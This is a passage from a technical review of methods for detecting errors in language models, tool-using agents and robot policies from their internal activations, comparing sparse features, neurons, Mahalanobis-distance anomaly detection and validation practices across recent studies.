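For language models, the case for sparse features is weaker. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on sparse features with ordinary probes when labels were scarce, classes were unequal in size, labels were wrong, or the data changed between training and testing. The sparse-feature probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. A team with 20 failures has both scarce labels and unequal classes, so this result is a strong reason not to train an autoencoder just to improve accuracy.

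Naagarajan and Streif searched 18 sets of sparse features from tool-using agents for any that were active in more than 10% of failing steps and less than 1% of successful ones. They found almost none. In the four cases they report in detail, the best single feature had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.65, while a distance computed from the whole activation scored between 0.64 and 0.80. When they tested as many random directions as there were features, the best direction did as well as the best feature. However, they trained the autoencoders that produced these features only on successful runs, so the training data had no examples of anything that happens only in failures. Training on all recorded runs, with the labels hidden, would be a fairer test.

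A combination of features could work even when a single feature fails. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) recorded the highest strength that each feature reached in a prompt. They report that partial least squares (PLS) regression on these values reliably predicted how unfaithful Gemma 2B's summary of the text would be. They also found that scrambling an input made more features active, especially in the middle layers, so the number of active features might also be a warning sign.

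In the same work, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on an image network's responses to 1.3 million images of random noise. Many of the resulting features still responded to recognisable categories when the researchers showed the network real photographs. A readable feature can therefore reflect what the network has learned in general, and its activity doesn't prove that the concept it is named after is present in the current input. This is why Ahmed and colleagues' check on new episodes matters.

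### Using neurons directly

The neurons inside a model's MLP layers can serve as features without extra training. Recent work disputes the view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which was largely why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoders provide. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes.

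Even when neurons are readable, there can be many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. In a reply to this line of work, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A detector for a larger model may therefore have more active neurons to consider.

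Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for a question about who wrote one of the Gospels and for one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron is active in unrelated contexts but adds the same word in both. This may help explain why Ahmed and colleagues, whose rule depends on when a neuron is active, could not name any MLP neurons in OpenVLA.

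Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts. Errors about different facts may therefore involve different neurons, so a single "error neuron" is unlikely. A detector would need to combine many neurons or find ones that track something more general, such as uncertainty.

Readable neurons could still help when labels are scarce, because a team can choose them by their descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used this approach to detect harmful text. An AI agent or a similarity search picked the neurons without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. A team with 20 failures could make a similar shortlist and fit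 only a few weights. However, errors may be harder to describe in advance than harmful text, which has a recognisable subject.

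## Detecting errors when only successes are on record

A team may have no recorded failures. Its model may be new or may rarely fail, and a robotics team will not want to cause accidents just to record them. Successes are easier to collect, so the team can describe the activations that accompany success and raise an alarm when a new activation lies far from them. Researchers call this anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution detection when the unusual inputs come from a different source than the usual ones. It misses errors whose activations resemble those of successes.

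### Measuring distance in standard deviations

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the mean activation of the successes. It treats a move of three units the same in every direction, even if successes often move that far in one direction and never in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Write m for the mean of the successes and C for their covariance matrix. The squared distance of a new activation x is

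D² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m) = Σⱼ lⱼ² / λⱼ

where lⱼ is how far x lies from the mean along the j-th principal component of the successes, and λⱼ is their variance along it. Each term is therefore a squared number of standard deviations. In the earlier ellipse, with variances of 9 and 1, a point three units from the centre along its length has D² = 1, and a point three units from the centre across it has D² = 9.

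Dividing by λⱼ gives low-variance components more weight, which can reveal errors that a straight-line distance misses. In the earlier example with x₁ = y + u and x₂ = u + e, the successes have a variance of about 200 along their first component and 0.125 along their second. A failure differs from a success by 2 in x₁, which adds 0.01 to D² along the first component and 16 along the second. The distance separates failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.99, even though it was fitted only to successes.

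### Too few successes to estimate the covariance

The two-coordinate example assumes that the engineer knows the covariance exactly. With 80 successes at a width of 4,096, the estimated covariance has no inverse, for the same reason as in Fisher's discriminant.

Ignoring the 4,017 directions with no estimated variance makes the distance useless. Each of the 80 successes then has a D² of 79²/80, or about 78, whatever its activations were. If the noise is equal in all directions, a new success scores about 1.6. A new failure scores about the same, because the remaining 79 directions contain only about 2% of the squared length of a typical class shift.

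Having more successes than dimensions doesn't solve the problem. With 8,192 successes and the same equal noise, the successes used to estimate the covariance have an average D² of 4,096, but new successes average about 8,200. This happens because the estimate makes some variances much too small, and the formula divides by them. An alarm threshold based on the original successes would trigger an alarm on practically every new run. Setting the threshold therefore requires separate successes, even when no failures are involved.

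### Diagonal scaling, shrinkage and truncation

Diagonal scaling avoids the problem by ignoring correlations between coordinates. It measures each coordinate in its own standard deviations and adds up the squares:

D² = Σⱼ (xⱼ − mⱼ)² / sⱼ²

This distance requires only one standard deviation per coordinate, and 80 successes are enough to estimate each to within about 8%. But it does not remove noise that coordinates share, and neither does standardising. In the two-coordinate example, a failure adds only 0.04 to the distance, and the AUROC is 0.50. If a thousand coordinates vary with topic, the distance counts an unusual topic a thousand times.

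Shrinking the covariance, as in the shrunken version of Fisher's discriminant, limits the weight of low-variance components. Full shrinkage (ρ = 1) ranks activations by straight-line distance. Even a little shrinkage can hide a signal in a low-variance component. In the two-coordinate example, ρ = 0.01 lowers the failure's extra distance from 16 to about 1.8.

A team with no recorded failures cannot choose ρ by comparing AUROCs. In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula for choosing ρ from unlabelled data alone, by minimising the expected squared error of the whole covariance matrix. This is a reasonable default, but high-variance components dominate the squared error, so the chosen ρ may be too large for an error signal in lower-variance components.

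Truncation keeps only the k components with the most variance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, argue for it when a team applies a large pretrained model to a narrow task, because the task may leave many directions almost unused and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies the noise in them. Their rule adds components, largest first, until they account for 95% of the variance. If the last one added has more than 1% of the largest component's variance, the rule stops there. Otherwise it continues to 99%. The rule needs no unusual examples, but it assumes that components with almost no variance are useless, which is wrong in the two-coordinate example.

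### How other components hide an error

The full distance can be a poor detector even when the covariance is known exactly. Suppose successes are normally distributed, and an error moves the activation by five standard deviations along one component. A detector that used only that component would catch almost every such error.

For a normal point, each component adds 1 to D² on average, with a variance of 2. Across 4,096 components, D² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of √8,192 ≈ 90.5. The error adds 5² = 25, just over a quarter of the standard deviation among successes.

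| Components in the distance | Standard deviation for successes | Added by the error | AUROC | Errors caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 90.5 | 25 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 20, including the affected one | 6.3 | 25 | 0.98 | almost 90% |
| 20, without the affected one | 6.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |

Reducing the dimension works very well here if the engineer keeps the right component, but a random choice of 20 components would include it only about once in 200 attempts. Without recorded failures, the engineer has no direct way to tell which component to keep.

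If an error is spread across many components, dropping components makes it harder to detect. An error that moves 500 components by one standard deviation each would add 500 to the full distance, more than five times the ordinary variation. Twenty randomly chosen components would include only two or three of the affected ones, so the error would add about 2.4 to a distance that normally varies by 6.3. Whether to reduce the dimension therefore depends on how errors affect the activations, which a record of successes does not show.

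### The dispute over low-variance components

Most of the evidence on which components to keep comes from image classifiers that receive unfamiliar pictures. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, used a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and showed it photographs of house numbers. Its last hidden layer had 512 dimensions. They measured each image's distance to the nearest class mean and found these AUROCs:

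| Components | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 |
| First 9 | 0.881 |
| 10th to 512th | 0.941 |

The first nine components held about 70% of the variance, but dropping them did not make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Unfamiliar images varied more than familiar ones even along components with very little variance, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those components a large weight. Recognising the ten classes, however, depended on the first nine components. A classifier using only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while one using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate.

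The distance captures information that the network's confidence does not. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined a version of the distance that ignores classes with a confidence-based score called ODIN. In one test on a type of unfamiliar image that the combined detector had not been trained on, its AUROC was 0.988, compared with 0.929 for the distance alone and 0.903 for ODIN alone.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a harder case than telling house numbers from animals and vehicles. The network was trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, a very similar collection. These images lay farther away than familiar ones along the first 120 components but not, on average, along the later ones. The later components still contributed a large part of D², so they obscured the difference,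 as in the 4,096-component example, and the AUROC was 0.750.

Their remedy, called relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

R = minₖ Dₖ² − D₀²

Dₖ² is the distance to the mean of class k, using the covariance within classes. D₀² is the distance to the mean of all the training data, using their overall covariance. A component along which the classes do not differ contributes almost the same amount to both distances, so it nearly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The AUROC rose to 0.811. In a simulation where the unfamiliar points differed along a single component, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

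The formula needs adapting for error detection because, if the only class is "success", the two distances are identical and R is zero for every input. A team could treat each task as a class, or compute D₀² from a broader set of activations, such as all its unlabelled runs. The cancellation also depends on estimating two covariance matrices accurately, and a small set of successes makes both estimates less accurate.

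The benefit varied with how the network was trained. When Ren and colleagues used a pretrained language model to spot customer requests outside the categories it was meant to handle, relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After they fine-tuned the model on the familiar requests, plain distance scored 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. They suggest that fine-tuning removes much of the variation that had made plain distance less accurate. On DNA sequences, however, relative distance still did much better after fine-tuning.

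*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared many more image models and found no number of components that suited all of them. Some models detected unfamiliar images well with a few leading components, while others needed most of them. One did best using mainly the low-variance components. Averaged over 12 models and five sets of unfamiliar images, plain and relative distance each missed 37.2% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of distance, since plain distance missed between 25.3% and 45.7% depending on the model.

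Using only familiar images, they could partly predict which models would do well. Their predictor multiplies the local intrinsic dimension by a measure of how steeply the variance within classes falls from one component to the next, and lower values went with better detection. Using it to choose how strongly to even out the lengths of the activations reduced the average miss rate from 37.2% to 35.3%. Because the predictor needs no examples of failure, it would be valuable to a team that has none, but it may not carry over from images to agents or language models.

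Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested truncation on three image models and four collections of familiar images. Truncation matched or beat the full Mahalanobis distance in 23 of 24 averages. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 on ImageNet, but none exceeded about 0.01 on the other three collections.

Kamoi and Kobayashi dropped the first 70% of the variance, while Bolluyt and Comaniciu dropped the last 1% or 5%. Both results are compatible with a useful signal in the middle components. The kind of unusual input also matters. An image of a house number may move the activation in directions in which familiar images hardly vary, while an image from a similar collection may differ mainly along the components that separate classes.

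Many ordinary classification errors probably resemble the second case. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the photograph may be familiar, with an activation that lies between the two class means. That would favour the leading components. None of these four studies tested this, because they all measured whether a detector could recognise unfamiliar inputs, regardless of whether the model handled them correctly.

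### Distance to successful agent runs

Naagarajan and Streif tested distance on real failures. Their main test used the customer-service tasks described earlier, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent and another language model playing the customer. A run succeeded if the airline's or shop's database ended in the correct state. Of 660 runs, only 64 succeeded.

They recorded the final layer's 4,096 numbers just before each of the agent's actions. Using only steps from successful runs, they computed each coordinate's mean and standard deviation, then scored every step by

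z = √( (1/d) Σⱼ ((xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ)² )

This is diagonal scaling, divided by the width so that scores are comparable across models of different sizes. A run's score is its highest step score. Each successful run was left out of the means and standard deviations used to score it.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation distance to successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 |
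| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.619 |
| Text distance to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgment | 0.433 |

Activation distance was statistically significantly better than transcript length at detecting errors, although with 64 successes the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.708 to 0.857. It worked about equally well in both domains, with AUROCs of 0.783 for the airline and 0.794 for the shop. As reported earlier, adjusting for length removes about a third of its advantage over guessing.

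The language model that judged the runs had the whole transcript but no access to the database. Some tasks required no change to the database, so politely handing the customer to a human could be a success in one run and a failure in another. The text distance was also fragile, falling from 0.805 to 0.547 on a similar set of runs when a different model played the customer, while the activation distance rose slightly.

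In 530 of the 596 failures, the agent stopped too early without having done anything that made the goal unreachable. Activation distance also caught some active mistakes that looked like normal work, such as a well-formed request to change an order with the made-up number #W0000000. It missed some very short runs, including one where the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human.

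Subtler failures were harder to find. For the 73 failures in which no tool returned an error message, the AUROC was 0.624, with a confidence interval that only just excluded chance. Naagarajan and Streif also ran seven tests in which agents used a calculator to answer school maths or financial questions, counting wrong answers as failures. The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.81. Activation distance did better than transcript length in four tests, equally well in one and worse in two.

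Naagarajan and Streif report that the separation lay mostly outside the main directions in which successful runs vary. They checked this on a smaller set of 165 runs and give no separate figures for the leading and remaining directions. In a second check that supports the finding, a detector that used only the leading direction did worse than the full distance on four of five datasets. An error signal spread over many components, as in the example with 500 affected components, would explain why a sum over all 4,096 coordinates worked.

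Some of their supporting results use scores that are too favourable. On the smaller set, they sometimes scored the 21 successes against a reference that included those same runs. The AUROC was then 0.842, but leaving each success out lowered it to 0.781. This changes two of their conclusions:

- They report that distance beat a supervised probe, 0.842 against 0.793. The probe's figure came from held-out runs, so the fair comparison is 0.781 against 0.793, which is roughly a tie.
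- They suggest that five successes can be enough for a reference. On the retail tasks, which had exactly five, the AUROC was 0.715 with each success included in its own reference and 0.473 with it left out. An AUROC based on five successes is very uncertain, but this is no evidence that five are enough.

When 90% of runs fail, the few successes may come mostly from easy tasks, so the distance may partly measure how much a new task resembles an easy one. Comparing successes and failures on the same task would test this. The approach would also be more convincing if it worked with an agent that usually succeeds, because that is when a team is likely to have only successes on record.

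### Robot policies and VLA-FAIL

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, applied the full Mahalanobis distance to two robot policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, using each policy's fine-tuning demonstrations as the reference data. Every recorded moment supplies an activation, so there are far more activations than demonstrations, though those from neighbouring moments are nearly identical. They added only 0.000001 to each variance to make sure the covariance matrix had an inverse.

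They also removed two sources of structural noise. Both policies generate movements from random noise, which changes the activations even when the camera image stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore read the activations from an extra pass that always starts with the same noise. The policies also plan a sequence of actions, with a separate activation vector for each action. The detector keeps a separate mean and covariance for each position in the sequence and uses the highest D² as the score.

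The second change, using a separate mean and covariance for each position, greatly improved detection. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real failures. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the failure rate. On a kitchen task with X-VLA, the change raised the score from 0.67 to 1.00, and on a task with a mixer from 0.74 to 0.98. These gains came from comparing activations only with others at the same position, without reducing the dimension.

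Distance's average performance over six physical tasks was 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, but these averages are not directly comparable because the two policies failed at different rates. Seligmann and colleagues paired distance with a consistency check that needs no activations. The robot carries out only the first part of each planned sequence and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts repeatedly give different positions for the arm, the policy is probably failing. The combined detector raises an alarm if either score is too high.

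The distance score was better at detecting failures when a robot repeated the same failed movement or fell back on a default action that didn't suit the scene, while the consistency check was better when the robot became jerky. On a drawer task with X-VLA, distance scored 0.90, consistency 0.83 and the combination 0.91. On a task with cups, the scores were 0.78, 0.97 and 0.93, so the combination did slightly worse than consistency alone. Running both added about 3 milliseconds to the 136 that X-VLA took for each plan.

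A detector can rank runs well and still miss most failures if its threshold is too high. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful runs, aiming for 5% false alarms. With so few runs, the usual rule places the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one odd success can push it far too high. On a block task with π0.5, distance had a reasonable precision-recall score of 0.73 but caught only 3% of failures at the chosen threshold. The combined detector caught 82%, thanks to the consistency check. A team with 80 successes might do better to set the threshold with most of them and fit a simpler reference on the rest.

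### Unusual successes and errors that look normal

A robot that succeeds in a kitchen it has never seen, or a language model that answers correctly in a language its developers never tested, would have activations far from the recorded successes. Conversely, Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instructions, because its activations and movements may both look normal. A similar problem arises when a language model repeats a common misconception, or when an agent books the wrong date using the same tools and steps as a correct booking.

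These cases limit even a perfect detector of unusual inputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are unusual and 30% of them fail, while 3% of the 900 ordinary runs fail. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unusual runs catches 30 failures, misses 27 and raises 70 false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.73. A better covariance estimate can't improve on this, because the missed failures occur in ordinary runs.

Distance is therefore most useful when unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures, as may happen when a robot moves to a new site. It is a weak choice for factual mistakes on familiar topics, which the model's confidence or a probe trained on even a few failures is more likely to detect.

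A team with no recorded failures can use the distance to find some. People can review the runs with the highest scores, add the false alarms to the reference, and save the real failures to train a probe. They should also review a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. Otherwise they will collect only unusual failures, and the probe will miss the same errors that the distance missed.

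## Testing whether the reduced detector works

A detector that scores well on the runs used to build it may fail on new ones. Reducing the dimension does not remove this risk, because choosing which dimensions to keep also fits the detector to those runs. A sound test therefore uses runs that played no part in building the detector, including the choice of dimensions. It also compares the detector with simpler ones, including some that use only the visible text. If the text-only detectors do equally well, there is little reason to record activations.

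### Splitting by question, task or episode

Many examples share a source. A language model may answer the same question four times, an agent may attempt the same task repeatedly, and one robot episode supplies hundreds of frames. If examples from one source appear in both the training and test sets, the detector can score well by recognising the source. In an extreme case, the model always fails on half the questions and always succeeds on the rest. A probe that only matched each test answer to training answers on the same question would then have an AUROC of 1, but would do no better than chance on new questions.

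All examples from one source should therefore go on the same side of the split. The right unit to hold out depends on how the team will use the detector. A robotics team that wants warnings on new tasks should hold out whole tasks, because held-out episodes of familiar tasks are an easier test.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* measured the effect of leakage between training and validation sets, using maths problems with at least four solutions each. When the researchers split the data by solution, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with the training set. For the smaller of their two models, this leakage barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.817 when they split by solution and 0.814 when they split by problem. But the difference in how often the probe missed two types of failure fell from 0.085 to 0.037 when they split by problem. Leakage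 can therefore affect more detailed findings even when the AUROC is stable.

The point where recording stops can also leak information. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* initially read activations up to the line where the model gives its final answer. A later audit of one set of logic questions found that 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer the model had given rather than predicting one. On maths problems, the recording also stopped if the correct number appeared, so its length depended on the label.

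### Fitting every choice inside the training folds

The nested validation described earlier should also cover the choice of layer, token and coordinates.

An example with pure noise shows why. Suppose 100 failures and 100 successes have 4,096 independent coordinates that contain no information about failure. An engineer uses all 200 examples to find the 20 coordinates that differ most between the classes, then runs five-fold cross-validation on those 20. By chance, each chosen coordinate differs by about 0.44 standard deviations, which puts the two class means about √20 × 0.44 = 2.0 apart. Because the engineer used the test examples to choose the coordinates, most of this gap reappears in every test fold. The apparent AUROC is about 0.89, although the true value is 0.5. With 20 failures and 80 successes, the same mistake gives about 0.98. If the engineer instead selects the coordinates using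 only the training set in each fold, the average AUROC is about 0.5.

Choosing the best layer on the test data causes a milder version of the same problem. With 25 failures, 75 successes and no signal, an AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.067 around 0.5, so the best of ten unrelated layers would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four text baselines, and acknowledges that this slightly favours the probe. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided the search by fixing the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth.

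Scores on training data can even rank detectors in the wrong order. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five probes on Llama 2 7B's activations as it answered questions about supplied passages. A second language model judged whether each passage supported the answer. On the development data, the simplest probe had the highest AUROC, 0.953, while one of the larger transformer probes scored 0.895. On 5,000 held-out answers, the simplest probe scored lowest, at 0.744, and that transformer probe scored highest, at 0.858.

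### Controls for a reduced detector

The engineer should use the same folds for the detector and the two controls discussed earlier, which are a full-width probe with a tuned penalty and a random projection to the same number of dimensions. A single random projection can score well by chance, so it is better to average over perhaps 20.

A third control is to shuffle the labels, which shows what score the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. The engineer must repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including any search over layers or coordinates.

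The test needs many shuffles, because the score from a single shuffle also varies by chance. If 3 of 200 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the usual estimate of the probability of scoring that well by chance is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 2%.

Shuffled labels can also show that the assumed level of chance is wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested whether probes could pick the best of several candidate answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, for reasons that could not be identified. The model runs its layers four times per token. At the eighth layer on the first run, a probe trained on the correct labels succeeded 40% of the time. That is 12 points above guessing but only 6 above the shuffled control, so about half of the apparent signal may have been an artefact.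 This estimate is rough because the paper used one shuffle per probe.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related test called a control task. They gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. An equivalent test for error detection would give each question a random label shared by all its answers, then deliberately split the answers to each question between training and test. A probe that predicted these labels well could recognise questions, so its results on any leaky split would deserve little trust.

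### Small tests and rare failures

Even a clean test is imprecise when it contains few failures. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ failures and n₀ successes:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₀ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₀ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.80 with 25 failures and 75 successes, the standard error is 0.057, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91, a range that includes both mediocre and very good detectors. Ten times as many successes would leave the interval unchanged to two decimal places. Four times as many failures and successes would narrow it to between 0.74 and 0.86.

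The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but answers to the same question are not. A grouped bootstrap handles this by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each, and recalculating the AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two detectors, the engineer should score both on the same draws and find the interval of the difference in AUROC. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a hard set of questions affects both detectors.

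When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. The detector in the earlier example caught 80% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 2% of runs failed instead of 5%, it would raise 160 true alarms and 980 false ones in 10,000 runs, so 14% of its alarms would be real. The same detector would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of failures and successes, where 89% of its alarms would be real.

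For half of the alarms to be real at a 2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6%. A test with 75 successes can't confirm a rate that low, because even if none of them raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. A team can therefore need hundreds of successes to choose a usable threshold, even when a few dozen failures are enough to show that the detector works better than guessing.

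### Why plots can mislead

A two-dimensional plot of the activations may not clearly separate supported from unsupported answers, even when a probe can. Salehmohamed and colleagues plotted activations with PCA and with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that near neighbours stay close together. Both plots showed only partial clustering of the two kinds of answer, yet the probes had held-out AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86.

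These results are compatible. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 means the class means are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart and the curves overlap by 44%. The classes would look badly mixed even when plotted along the detector's own direction, and a PCA plot may leave that direction out.

t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method that starts from a graph of near neighbours, have another weakness here. In the earlier two-class model at full width, a point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class only about 54% of the time. A plot built from neighbours would therefore show one mixed cloud despite an excellent linear boundary.

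Clear clusters can also mislead. At some settings, t-SNE breaks random noise into clumps, and the sizes of the clumps and the distances between them often mean little. Real clusters may reflect something other than errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a PCA plot of the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B in which refusals form a distinct group. Nearly all those refusals began with the same stock phrase about a knowledge cutoff, so the group may mostly reflect the words the model was about to generate. At layer 14, the same kind of plot shows correct answers, wrong answers and refusals heavily mixed, although that layer is in the range where the correctness probe performed close to its best.

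Plots along directions chosen using labels need more care. As the earlier coin-toss example showed, training examples can form two clean clusters even when the activations are pure noise, so these plots should contain only held-out examples.

### Measuring what activations add to the text

A detector can pass all these tests and still be unnecessary. The question, the answer, its length and the model's token probabilities may already predict the error. For agents, transcript length is one such baseline. Comparing activations and text separately does not settle the matter, because two detectors with the same AUROC may catch the same errors or different ones. Li and colleagues therefore measured the gain from adding activations to everything else:

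gain = AUROC(visible information + activations) − AUROC(visible information)

Signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers are available without access to activations, but an ordinary user may not see them.

Combining activations with text features can go wrong when the activations have thousands of times more dimensions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes an early combined probe that joined 24,576 activation values to a handful of text features, then compressed them all with PCA. In one dataset, the text features kept 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe was practically an activation probe. The remedy was to compress only the activations and add the text features afterwards.

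Li and colleagues used stacking, which avoids the problem by reducing each kind of information to one score. They trained separate classifiers on features such as the answer's content, its form, the model's confidence and the prompt. A logistic regression then combined the scores, with or without an extra score from the activations. They fitted this regression on scores for examples that the separate classifiers had not trained on. Otherwise, a full-width probe that separated its training examples perfectly would have received far too much weight.

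### How strong the text baseline has to be

Li and colleagues used two computer security tasks. In one, a model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. An answer counted as an error if the number did not exist in the catalogue. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Visible information | Activations | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
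| Catalogue numbers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| The same, with Llama's full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Activations had a higher AUROC on catalogue numbers than on multiple choice, but they added less to the baseline. For Qwen, a baseline using only the catalogue number reached an AUROC of 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both training and test data, so this baseline may have partly memorised which ones the model tends to invent. It might do worse on numbers absent from the training data, and activations might then add more.

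There was also little room for improvement. The gains on catalogue numbers closed about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC, compared with 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama (with its full response included) on multiple choice. By this measure, activations were about equally useful on both tasks.

A better way of reading the activations did not change the result much. For Qwen, Li and colleagues rewrote each catalogue number as its own statement that the number exists, and recorded new activations for that statement. This raised the AUROC of activations alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but increased the gain only from 0.002 to 0.004.

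Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 because the original baseline had left out the explanation that Llama wrote with its answer. The baseline's classifier can matter as much as its text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a probe predicted whether Qwen3's solutions to hard maths problems were correct, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe should beat the best detector that used no activations by at least 0.05. That detector, which combined decision trees on 11 text features, such as how often the solution backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the probe missed the target.

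A logistic regression on the same 11 features scored only 0.755 and 0.738. If the researchers had compared the probe only with this regression, it would have met the target on both models. Activations still contributed something, since adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041.

By contrast, Salehmohamed and colleagues compared their probes with four measures of text similarity, which had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42. Guessing would score 0.5, so beating these measures is weak evidence that activations add any information beyond the text. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

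### Gains that depend on the model

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* recorded activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Its baselines therefore used only the question: its words, simple features such as its length and any year it named, its subject, and a rough category of expected difficulty. On the study's own 784 questions, the probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the best baseline and 70.0% for always predicting failure. The probe's gain over the best baseline was 2.4 percentage points, about a fifth of its 12.4-point gain over always predicting failure.

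The gain was 3.0 points on questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff. On the obscure questions among these, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. All these differences are within the variation between folds.

The result did not hold for every model. On two established sets of factual questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, activations added 25 and 21 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama refused 63% of the questions in the first set, and the study counted refusals as incorrect, so the probe might have predicted refusals rather than errors. Without the refusals, Llama's gains were still 21 and 18 points.

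Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 6 points on the first set. The study suggests that the difference comes from Llama's later training, which taught it to refuse questions it tended to get wrong, but no experiment isolated this cause. The text baselines were also simple classifiers, so a stronger classifier of the question text might narrow Llama's gap.

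### Difficulty and answers to the same question

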